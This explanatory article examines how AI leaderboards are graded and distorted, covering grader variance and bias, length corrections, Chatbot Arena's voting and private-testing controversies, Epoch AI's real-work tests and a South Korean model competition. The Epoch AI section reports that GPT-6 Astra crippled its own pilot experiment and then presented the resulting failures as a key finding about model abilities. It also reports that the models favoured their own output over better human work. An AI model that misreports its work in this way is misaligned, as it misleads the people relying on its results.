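| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Run not completed | 7.64 |

Ayyagari, who works at Google, did not isolate the cause. A plausible cause is that cloud servers process requests in batches of varying size, which slightly changes the rounding in the calculations. Haiku's steadiness may be partly due to the platform reusing stored responses.

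Gemini gave the same verdict all 10 times on 87.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Most of these disagreements canceled out over 500 prompts. Each grader ranked the same model first in every run, and Gemini's top five always contained the same five models. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and in more than half of all pairs of runs, its top three did not contain the same three models.

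Grading models also differ in the average score they give on MT-Bench. A score of 8.5 would be well below average from Gemini and well above average from Sonnet 4.6, so two published MT-Bench scores are comparable only if the same model graded both.

### Swapping the grader

Ayyagari then compared the graders' Arena-Hard rankings with each other. Ten models make 45 pairs.

| Graders | Kendall's tau | Model pairs in opposite order |
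|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | About 3 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | About 5 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | About 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | About 8 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | About 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | About 13 |

Ayyagari's conclusion that swapping the grader reorders roughly a fifth to a quarter of the pairs of models describes swaps between Gemini and one of the Sonnet models, which reverse 18% to 29% of pairs. Swapping Gemini and Haiku reverses only about 7%. Haiku's ranking was closer to Gemini's than to either Sonnet's, so graders from the same developer do not necessarily agree most with each other. On AlpacaEval, no swap reversed more than about three pairs.

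The Arena-Hard figures may not apply to the official leaderboard. A length limit cut off about 13% of the models' answers, and graders may differ in how harshly they mark an unfinished answer. Ayyagari also showed the opponent's answer first every time, whereas the official procedure uses both orders.

Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the list, where models had similar scores. With Gemini as the grader, six of the nine pairs of adjacent models on Arena-Hard were too close to separate statistically. A perfectly consistent grader would also have left six pairs unresolved, because the uncertainty came mainly from which 500 prompts were chosen.

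### Fifteen expected orderings

Ayyagari also listed 15 pairs of models in which one should beat the other. Seven of these expectations came from how developers position their models, four from public leaderboards, two from model generations and two from Ayyagari's own judgment. An expectation passed if it held in all 10 runs of every grader with complete results. Twelve passed with Gemini as the only grader, and eight passed with all the graders. The table shows how many of the 10 runs supported each of the seven that failed.

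| Expected order | Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro over Qwen3-235B | Arena-Hard | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash over Flash-Lite | AlpacaEval | 10 | 0 | 9 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 over Opus 4.1 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 over Haiku 4.5 | Arena-Hard | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick over Llama 3.3 70B | AlpacaEval | 6 | 10 | 10 | – |
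| Qwen3-235B over Qwen3-Next-80B | AlpacaEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 over Qwen3-235B | AlpacaEval | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Ayyagari attributes the first three failures to graders that disagree with each other. More runs would not help with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B, because each grader gave the same answer on every run. The case of the two Opus models is less clear, because three of the graders split their verdicts almost evenly between them. Those graders mostly fail to tell the models apart, so they hardly contradict Gemini's verdict.

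In the fourth and fifth rows, the same grader gave different results on different runs. All the graders favored the expected winner overall, but a single Gemini run had a 40% chance of putting the two Llama models in the opposite order. The Llama models' win rates were 39.6% and 39.3%, close enough to call a tie. Averaging several runs would reduce this problem.

The graders all agreed on the last two failures, so these don't show that the graders were unreliable. Both expectations were Ayyagari's own and may have been wrong. Five of the other 13 orderings failed. Ayyagari chose the pairs by hand, so this is not an estimate of how many published rankings would fail.

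### Length, position and self-preference

Length may explain why Qwen3-235B beat Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. When Ayyagari counted only prompts where a model's answer was about as long as its opponent's, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5, as judges, put Opus ahead.

Some early graders favored longer answers even when the extra text added nothing new. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by repeating the items of a list in new words. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time. More recently, *Reliability without Validity* found almost no correlation between length and verdict on MT-Bench (below 0.011 for each of 21 graders). But it used a single grading prompt, and the Opus result suggests that length can still decide a close comparison.

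Graders can also favor an answer because of its position. *Reliability without Validity* had 17 graders judge the same pairs in both orders. On average, swapping the answers changed the verdict on 10% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of pairs on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 4% and 2% of pairs, respectively, and Qwen 3 8B on 19% and 37%, although Qwen was the most consistent grader when the order stayed the same. Repeating a test in the same order cannot reveal position bias, because a biased grader may make the same mistake every time.

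A grader's preference for its own answers is harder to measure, because those answers may be better. Gemini was the only grader that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B, which could reflect self-preference or a difference in how graders treat unfinished answers. Li and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's ranking with one based on people's votes. On average, GPT-4 Turbo ranked OpenAI's models 0.6 positions higher than people did, and Anthropic's 0.8 lower.

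Self-preference doesn't always change the ranking. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), Mistral Large gave itself a win rate of 45.5%, while GPT-4 Turbo gave it 32.7%. Mistral Large also gave the other models higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, but by smaller margins. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large all ranked the five models in the same order, with Mistral Large third.

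### AlpacaEval's length correction

Dubois and colleagues also showed how much length could distort AlpacaEval. GPT-4 Turbo is the fixed opponent, so its normal answers have a win rate of 50% by definition. Telling it to give as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, while telling it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

Their correction fits an equation to the grader's verdicts:

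chance of winning = logistic(model + length + question)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. The model term represents how good the model is relative to its opponent, the length term represents how much the difference in length helps or hurts it, and the question term represents how the question's difficulty affects the result. Once the equation is fitted, recalculating with the length term set to zero gives an estimate of how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

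Suppose model A writes long answers and model B short ones, and the question term is zero.

| | Model term | Length term | Original win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.8 | +0.6 | **45%** | 31% |
| B | −0.5 | −0.7 | 23% | **38%** |

In March 2024, this correction moved GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4, up 20 places, as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A Mistral model tuned by Snorkel AI, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. GPT-4-0613 went from trailing the Mistral model by 19 points to leading it by 0.2, although neither the answers nor the grader's verdicts had changed.

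The correction made the test harder to game. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise, normal and detailed instructions, and AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length could still move one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

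Arena-Hard can apply a similar correction for length and formatting. Telling Llama 3.1 70B to explain things in detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5. With the correction, it scored 39.8 with that instruction and 41.7 without it.

These corrections rest on the debatable assumption that a fair comparison is between answers of equal length. A user who wants a quick reply may prefer an answer because it is short, and the corrections remove that advantage too.

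### The best grader depends on the test

A leaderboard could try to avoid these problems by using the best available grader, but this requires ranking the graders. *Reliability without Validity* ranked them by Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the correct or human verdict beyond what chance would produce. It used MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, which consists of pairs with one preferred and one rejected answer.

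| Grader | Rank on MT-Bench | Rank on JudgeBench | Rank on RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

According to the study's text, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are the only graders in the top three on all three tests. In its detailed results, however, Opus is fourth on RewardBench, 0.001 behind third place, so strictly only Gemini qualifies.

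The ranking of graders also depends on the measure used. By simple percentage agreement, Gemini beats Opus on JudgeBench by 96.4% to 95.6%, a difference of about three questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first on MT-Bench. Choosing a grader so raises the same questions about tasks and scoring as choosing any other model. The top graders come from companies whose own models compete on the leaderboards those graders would score.

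### Remedies and their limits

Using several graders can cancel out some individual biases. Li and colleagues combined GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, and their combined ranking had a correlation of 0.965 with people's votes, compared with 0.932 for GPT-4 Turbo alone and 0.952 for Gemini 1.5 Pro alone. Claude 3 Opus reached only 0.770. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) also tried a panel of different models on Arena-Hard. But a panel does not remove a bias that its members share. All three graders with complete AlpacaEval results put Qwen3-235B above Opus 4.5, so averaging their verdicts would not have corrected for length.

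With a rubric, as on GDP.pdf, the grader checks each answer against specific criteria instead of giving an overall verdict. This reduces the influence of the grader's taste in style. But someone has to choose the criteria, the grader can still misjudge whether an answer meets them, and a longer answer has more chances to meet each one.

Reference answers help when a question has a correct solution, but they can't settle matters of taste, such as which of two travel blogs is more engaging. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a grader on 10 math questions, each judged in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases. That fell to six when GPT-4 solved the problem before grading, and to three when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had written separately. The answers it was grading had misled it even on problems it could solve. GPT-4o scored only 56.6% in *JudgeBench*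 (2024), where guessing would score about 50%, even though it used Arena-Hard's prompt, which also asks for a solution first. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% in 2026, which suggests that graders have become much better at recognizing correct answers.

For questions of taste, testers can check the grader against people. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, slightly more than the experts agreed with each other (81%). With ties included, these figures fall to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with the experts rose from about 70% for closely matched models, whose order is hardest to establish, to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

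People's preferences are also an imperfect standard. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a "silver standard" because its voters may respond more to surface features than to accuracy. The site has introduced its own correction for style.

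## Chatbot Arena: ranking by public vote

Chatbot Arena replaces the AI grader with votes from the public. It has no fixed questions or answer key, so developers have no complete set of answers to leak or memorize. The ranking depends on who votes, what they ask, which answers they prefer, and which versions of a model its developer enters.

### From votes to ratings

A visitor types a prompt, receives answers from two anonymous models, and picks one or declares a tie. The site then shows the models' names. It counts only votes cast before the names appear, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

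Ranking models by their share of wins would favor those that happened to meet weak opponents. The site therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, which gives each model a rating R and predicts:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A computer calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The number 400 only sets the scale, so a 400-point lead means 10 to 1 odds of winning a vote.

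On November 22, 2026, Arena (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first among text models with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. A 7-point lead gives Carbon a 51% chance of beating Argon (1/(1 + 10^(−7/400)) ≈ 0.51).

| Lead in rating points | Chance of winning a vote |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 7 (first over second place) | 51% |
| 26 (first over tenth place) | 54% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 400 | 91% |

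A visitor who compared Carbon with the tenth-place model 100 times would prefer Carbon about 54 times, a difference that is hard to notice in ordinary use.

The formula can also compare two models that voters have never seen side by side. If A beats B in 60% of votes, A's odds against B are 1.5 to 1. If B beats C in 64%, B's odds against C are 1.78 to 1. Multiplying the two gives A odds of 2.67 to 1 against C, or a 73% chance of winning. This works only if all voters judge the models by roughly the same standard.

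### The site in 2026

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena, which shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Arena said at the time that it had more than 5 million monthly users. By November, its text leaderboard had 9.2 million votes on 427 models, and the company also ran leaderboards for coding, images, video and documents.

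Arena sells evaluations to businesses, including the developers whose models it ranks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that annualized revenue from these sales had reached $100 million.

The text leaderboard is meant to show which model is best at everyday chat, and its order differs from that of the Intelligence Index. Carbon led both lists in early November. But no OpenAI model was in Arena's top ten on November 22, including GPT-6 Astra, which was second on version 5 of the index when it launched. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked 29th with 1,482 points, below the older Kimi K3, which ranked 22nd with 1,488.

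A gap of 6 points may be due to chance, so Arena publishes a range of plausible ranks, called the rank spread, beside each model's position. It calculates the spread from all the models' margins of error. In one version of the list from before Gemini 4 Neon joined, the ninth-place model had a spread from 4th to 20th.

### A first place that depended on two votes

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing two specific votes from a set of about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes was enough to put a different model first.

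The two votes were chosen because they mattered most, and removing two at random would almost never have changed which model ranked first. Suppose models A and B have met 1,000 times and A has won 501. Deleting three of A's wins puts B ahead by 499 to 498. The finding therefore shows that the top two models were practically tied, which a margin of error would also show.

This matters because Arena routinely discards far more than two votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes a July 2025 filter that limits how often the same prompt can count and removes about 10% of votes. A September 2025 filter removes votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. Both filters are reasonable, but when two models are this close, a slightly different filter could change which one ranks first.

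### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, and it appeared in second place on Chatbot Arena. According to the news article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they didn't find Maverick better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered an experimental version "optimized for conversationality," which was different from the one users could download.

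Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and added the released version to the site. Wiggers (2025) reported in TechCrunch that the released version entered in 32nd place, 30 places below the experimental version of the same name. Its answers were plainer and more concise than the experimental version's, which were long and chatty with many emojis.

Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have been clearer about having customized the model to appeal to voters, and it promised to update its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* gives the rules as of April 2026. To get a leaderboard score before release, a developer must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the released version.

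That rule would have prevented the mismatch, but it doesn't stop a developer from tuning the model it sells to please Arena's voters. Maverick was not the only model whose high rank surprised people. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, grew suspicious when a Gemini model led the list by a wide margin but did worse than he expected when he used it. He preferred Claude 3.5, which ranked much lower.

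### Subtracting the effect of style

Arena already had a partial remedy for answers that win on presentation, called style control, which it introduced in August 2024. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the method. Like AlpacaEval's length correction, style control adds terms for style to the statistical model. These terms cover how two answers differ in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and lists.

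The length term uses the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between short answers than between long ones. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20/1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20/60, or 0.33.

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A always writes 300 tokens and B writes 100. The length term is 200/400, or 0.5. If voters' preference for longer answers adds 80 rating points per unit of the length term, A gains a 40-point advantage and wins 56% of the votes. The ordinary formula would rate A 40 points above B. Style control attributes those 40 points to length and gives the two models the same rating.

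Most models' answers vary in length, so the calculation can estimate how much length affects votes by comparing a model's win rate when its answer is the longer one with its win rate when its answer is the shorter one.

When Arena introduced style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On difficult prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the then-current ChatGPT model, and Llama 3.1 405B climbed to third. Length had the largest effect of the four style features Arena controlled for.

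Style control can remove too much, because a long answer may win by explaining its reasoning, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot separate this from voters simply preferring length. It can also remove too little, because it corrects only for the features it measures. The original four did not include emojis or a cheerful tone, which could both have helped Maverick, and Arena later developed a correction for these. The right correction also depends on the task. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary formula for its search leaderboard after noticing that style affected votes differently there.

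Arena has since used the same technique on other biases. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons between two random models. Voters in these comparisons favored the answer on the left and models from the same developer as the one they had been chatting with. Arena added a term for each bias before it started counting these votes in May.

### Private tests and unequal data

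Style control is applied after people vote. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines an earlier stage, when developers decide which models to enter. The team analyzed data on 2 million comparisons and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Most of them worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the site. They began the study after noticing that voters saw one of Cohere's models less often than its closed rivals.

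The site let developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such models from Meta in the month before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories. A developer could test many variants, publish the one with the highest score and never reveal the others.

They also found that a few companies received much of the data. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% of it and Google's 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of all comparisons. No model from Reka, a small startup, took part in more than 3.3% on any day.

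These prompts are valuable because people often ask the same things again. Of the prompts that Cohere received through the site in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. A developer that runs its own model sees every prompt the site sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer has to rely on published data or request a sample of up to 20%.

To measure how much training on Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only the mix of training data. They tested each version on MMLU and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, using GPT-4o as the grader.

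| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, while the MMLU score fell slightly. The training seems to have taught the model to answer the kind of prompt Arena visitors write, without adding general knowledge.

Removing old models from the vote can also distort the ratings, because prompts change over time and a retired model keeps a rating based on the old ones. Singh and colleagues found that the site had stopped or almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models without telling their developers. In their simulation with four models, retiring one before the prompts changed produced a different final ranking.

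### How the best of many equal variants gains points

When a developer publishes only its best variant's rating, luck inflates that rating, just as reporting the best of several effort settings inflates a test score. Suppose a developer submits several copies of one model with a true rating of 1,200, and different voters judge each copy on different prompts. The table shows the average rating of the highest-scoring copy.

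| Copies tested | Best rating if the standard error is 10 points | Best rating if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 1,206 | 1,203 |
| 10 | 1,215 | 1,208 |
| 27 | 1,220 | 1,210 |
| 50 | 1,222 | 1,211 |

More votes make each rating more precise and so reduce the gain. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many votes.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, to the live Chatbot Arena site. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The team then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

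The paper's simulations produced larger gains than the table shows. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. The simulated variants differed in true quality, so part of each gain came from finding a better model, and the size of the gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ.

### Arena's reply

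Arena published a response that disputed most of these findings.

| Criticism | Arena's reply |
|---|---|
| Open models get little of the data | Open models account for 40.9%; the 8.8% figure it disputes leaves out open-weight models such as Llama |
| Private testing can add 100 points | The simulation assumed an arbitrary spread; the real gain is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and fades as new votes arrive |
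| Identical copies can get different scores | The margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
| Large developers get special treatment | Any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for; Cohere tested nine in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI |
| The testing policy was secret | It had been public since March 1, 2024 |
| Training on Arena data yields a 112% gain | The experiment used Arena-Hard, which has an AI grader and no human votes |
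| Some developers' models appear more often | The site shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience, whoever made them |

The paper and Arena report similar shares of data for open models. The paper's figure is 38.6% (29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source models), and Arena's is 40.9%. But 124 models shared the 38.6%, while OpenAI alone had about half as much.

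Arena's estimate of 11 points is plausible because it matches the table's result for 50 copies and a standard error of 5 points. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had a margin of error of 10 points after 4,273 votes, which implies a standard error of about 5. An 11-point advantage corresponds to a small difference in quality, raising the chance of winning a vote from 50% to 52%, but it can have a much larger effect on rank. On the November 22 list, adding 11 points to the tenth-place model would have tied it for third.

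The reply about identical copies is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who tests many copies and publishes the best one is exploiting noise.

New votes remove this kind of luck. If the top copy's score is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes, 2,000 new votes will cut the excess to about 10 points, and 18,000 new votes will cut it to about 2. But more votes won't remove the advantage of choosing the variant that voters like most. Arena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. Whether it is a benefit depends on how closely voters' taste matches the needs of the people who will use the model.

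Arena is right that the policy was public. The March 2024 rules from LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, let developers test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. But Arena also promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear to everyone.

Arena is also right that an AI grader's judgments are not human votes, so the training experiment doesn't show how many rating points a developer would gain from real voters. The experiment is still relevant, because Arena-Hard's prompts came from the site and its rankings closely match the site's own.

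Arena has since adopted some of the changes Singh and colleagues wanted. It lists retired models publicly and gives less weight to comparisons that occur very often. Since September 2025, it has labeled a privately tested model's score "preliminary" until enough people have voted on it after release. It has not agreed to publish every variant's score or to limit how many variants a developer may test at once, the two proposals that would do most to prevent selection. Its 2026 rules still allow developers to test several variants and keep results private.

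### Voters with opposite tastes

Even with honest entries and unlimited votes, a single rating can hide disagreement among voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank them from a to f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse. The model earlier in the alphabet then wins every pairing 60 to 40, so Bradley-Terry puts a first and f last.

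Suppose each person tries the top three models and keeps a favorite. Those three are the majority's favorites but the minority's least favorites, and the model the minority likes best is ranked last.

The researchers also construct a second population of ten equal groups, in which every pair has the same 60 to 40 split as in the first. Everyone's favorite in this second population is a, b or c, so the same top three suits everyone. Bradley-Terry gives both populations the same ranking because it uses only the vote totals for each pair, not which votes came from the same person.

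Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard of fairness called local stability. A top-k list is locally stable if, for each model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to all k models on it. With k = 3, the limit is 33%. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to a, b and c, so the list fails. Ranking a first and f second would fix this, because every user's favorite would then be in the top two.

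Their method builds a list in rounds, each time looking for models that suit the people whom the earlier choices served badly. This requires asking the same person to compare several pairs. The proven guarantee allows the share of dissatisfied users to reach about 16 times the limit. For a top ten, that is more than 100%, so it guarantees nothing for a list of that length. The method did much better than this in simulations.

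The researchers also tested Arena's top 20 models. They used a public set of about 140,000 votes to simulate voters in 20 groups, one for each common type of prompt. When voters within each group had very similar tastes, the Bradley-Terry ranking failed the standard for both the top four and the top five. With more varied tastes it failed only for the top five, and with very varied tastes it never failed. The new method met the standard every time.

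These voters were simulated, so the test doesn't show how many real visitors the current ranking serves badly. The groups were also based on prompt types, and Arena already publishes separate rankings for many of those. A category ranking helps someone who wants a model for coding, but it helps less when people prefer different answers to the same prompt, for example because some want a brief answer and others a thorough one.

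In a list built this way, second place would go to a model that many people prefer to the first, even if most people dislike it. Such a list would help a person who plans to try several models, but a company choosing one model for all its customers would probably still want the one that wins the most votes.

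## Work graded by experts: two cases that contradict an index

A voter on Chatbot Arena picks the better of two answers, even if neither is good enough to use. People who know a job can judge whether a model's work would be acceptable in it. In 2026, two such judgments each contradicted a well-known index. Epoch AI found a large gap between two models that roughly tie on its own index, and in a national competition, the South Korean government eliminated the team with the highest Intelligence Index score.

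### Epoch AI's own work as a test

In February 2026, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand his own tasks to AI, which failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version of the experiment from October. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

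Epoch AI marks the results against a rubric, a list of the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. A model's score is the share of requirements it meets, and 100% means it could take over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that 65% is still a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back all of that work if a person had submitted it.

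*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how newer models did on the test in November. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, but the two leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index were now far apart in their results.

| Model | Epoch Capabilities Index | Score on Epoch AI's work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
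| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | Roughly tied with GPT-6.2 Astra | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 | 65% |

Both times, the Claude model did better against Astra on Epoch AI's work than on the index. In October it was 3 points behind on the index but level on the work, and in November it was level on the index but 17 points ahead on the work.

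### What the graders faulted

The models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on those that required judgment. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and let them use so few tokens that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still crammed too much information into a chart that an Epoch AI designer had kept simple.

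The November report found similar weaknesses. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a good reason not to use them as graders.

Most benchmarks hardly test these skills. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of professional work and concluded that even their tasks are too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job. For example, a model that would misread the purpose of an experiment loses no points if the test states that purpose.

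The two models may also have reached the same index score through different strengths. If GPT-6.2 Astra is strongest in mathematics, as Lee found GPT-6 Astra to be, that skill raises its index score but helps little with designing a chart or writing a short article.

### How much a few tasks can show

With so few tasks, the size of the gap is uncertain. Suppose the November test also had 11 tasks. If Fable 5.2's lead varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average lead would have a standard error of 6 points, and a 17-point lead would be very unlikely to be chance. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be 9, and chance could explain the gap. Tasks in the same area probably reward the same skills, so 11 of them may provide less evidence than 11 unrelated tasks.

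The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organization now partly automates that work. If the test had kept it as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had scored 100% on it, the model's average would have been about 68%. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult, but also makes it more likely that no model will pass any task.

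Epoch AI's standard is one employer's, and its staff were judging whether software could replace them. That could make them strict, but strictness alone would not favor Claude over Astra. Knowing which model had done the work could lead them to favor Claude, and Hong and colleagues don't say in their October summary whether the graders knew. Hiding the models' names would reduce this risk, although an experienced grader might still recognize a model's style.

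The ranking also depends on partial credit. If Epoch AI had counted only tasks that met its employee standard, all six models would have tied at zero. A lower standard would have given a third result, since two Claude models reached contractor level in analyzing a data center.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report another test of professional work in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first on the test's 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance, law and biology, although they found it poor at software engineering. Their company, SemiAnalysis, chose fields where it expects the most advanced models to have the greatest impact. A law firm and a research group could therefore both rely on tests of professional work and choose different models.

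### South Korea's competition

In the South Korean competition, the Ministry of Science and ICT is choosing which domestic teams should receive public support, including scarce AI chips, to develop a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that other products can build on. The ministry eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI in the first round, in January 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage advanced, and the startup Motif Technologies later joined them.

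For the second round, the ministry asked Artificial Analysis to test the four models. Seo's report of August 13 gives their scores on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index: 47 for Motif 3, 37 for Upstage's Solar Open 2, 35 for SK Telecom's A.X-K2 and 31 for LG's K-EXAONE 2.0. The ministry eliminated Motif five days later.

The index was worth only a quarter of the total. Seo's breakdown of the results (2026) gives the official formula, with the highest score and the average for each part.

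| Part | Maximum | Judged by | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 25 | Artificial Analysis | Motif, 11.9 | 9.48 |
| Korean benchmark | 15 | National Information Society Agency (NIA) | SK Telecom, 13.4 | 13.05 |
| Expert review | 35 | 10 outside experts | LG, 29.5 | 28.75 |
| Professional users | 15 | 49 heads of AI startups | SK Telecom, 11.6 | 10.53 |
| Public users | 10 | 185 members of the public | LG, 7.6 | 7.03 |

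The experts came from industry, universities and research institutes. They could award 10 points for strategy and technology, 10 for results and plans, and 15 for the team's expected impact and contribution. Much of their mark depended on the team's plans rather than the quality of the model's answers. For the public panel, the ministry selected 200 people at random within quotas for sex and age, and 185 took part.

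### How the teams scored

Han (2026) reported in *Second Round of Dokpamo* that Motif received 24.6 points for benchmarks, 27.1 from experts and 14.1 from users, for a total of 65.8. The ministry did not publish the other teams' scores for all three parts, but most of them can be worked out. Ahn Se-jun (2026), writing for iNews24, gives the gap between first and fourth place in each part. On benchmarks it was 4.0 points, so the lowest team had 20.6. The index scores and NIA results show that this can only have been LG. LG's total was 69.0, including 29.5 from experts, which leaves 18.9 from users.

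The same method gives the rest of the table. The estimated scores could be off by about 0.2 points.

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | **19.1** | **70.6** |
| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | **29.5** | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | **24.6** | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

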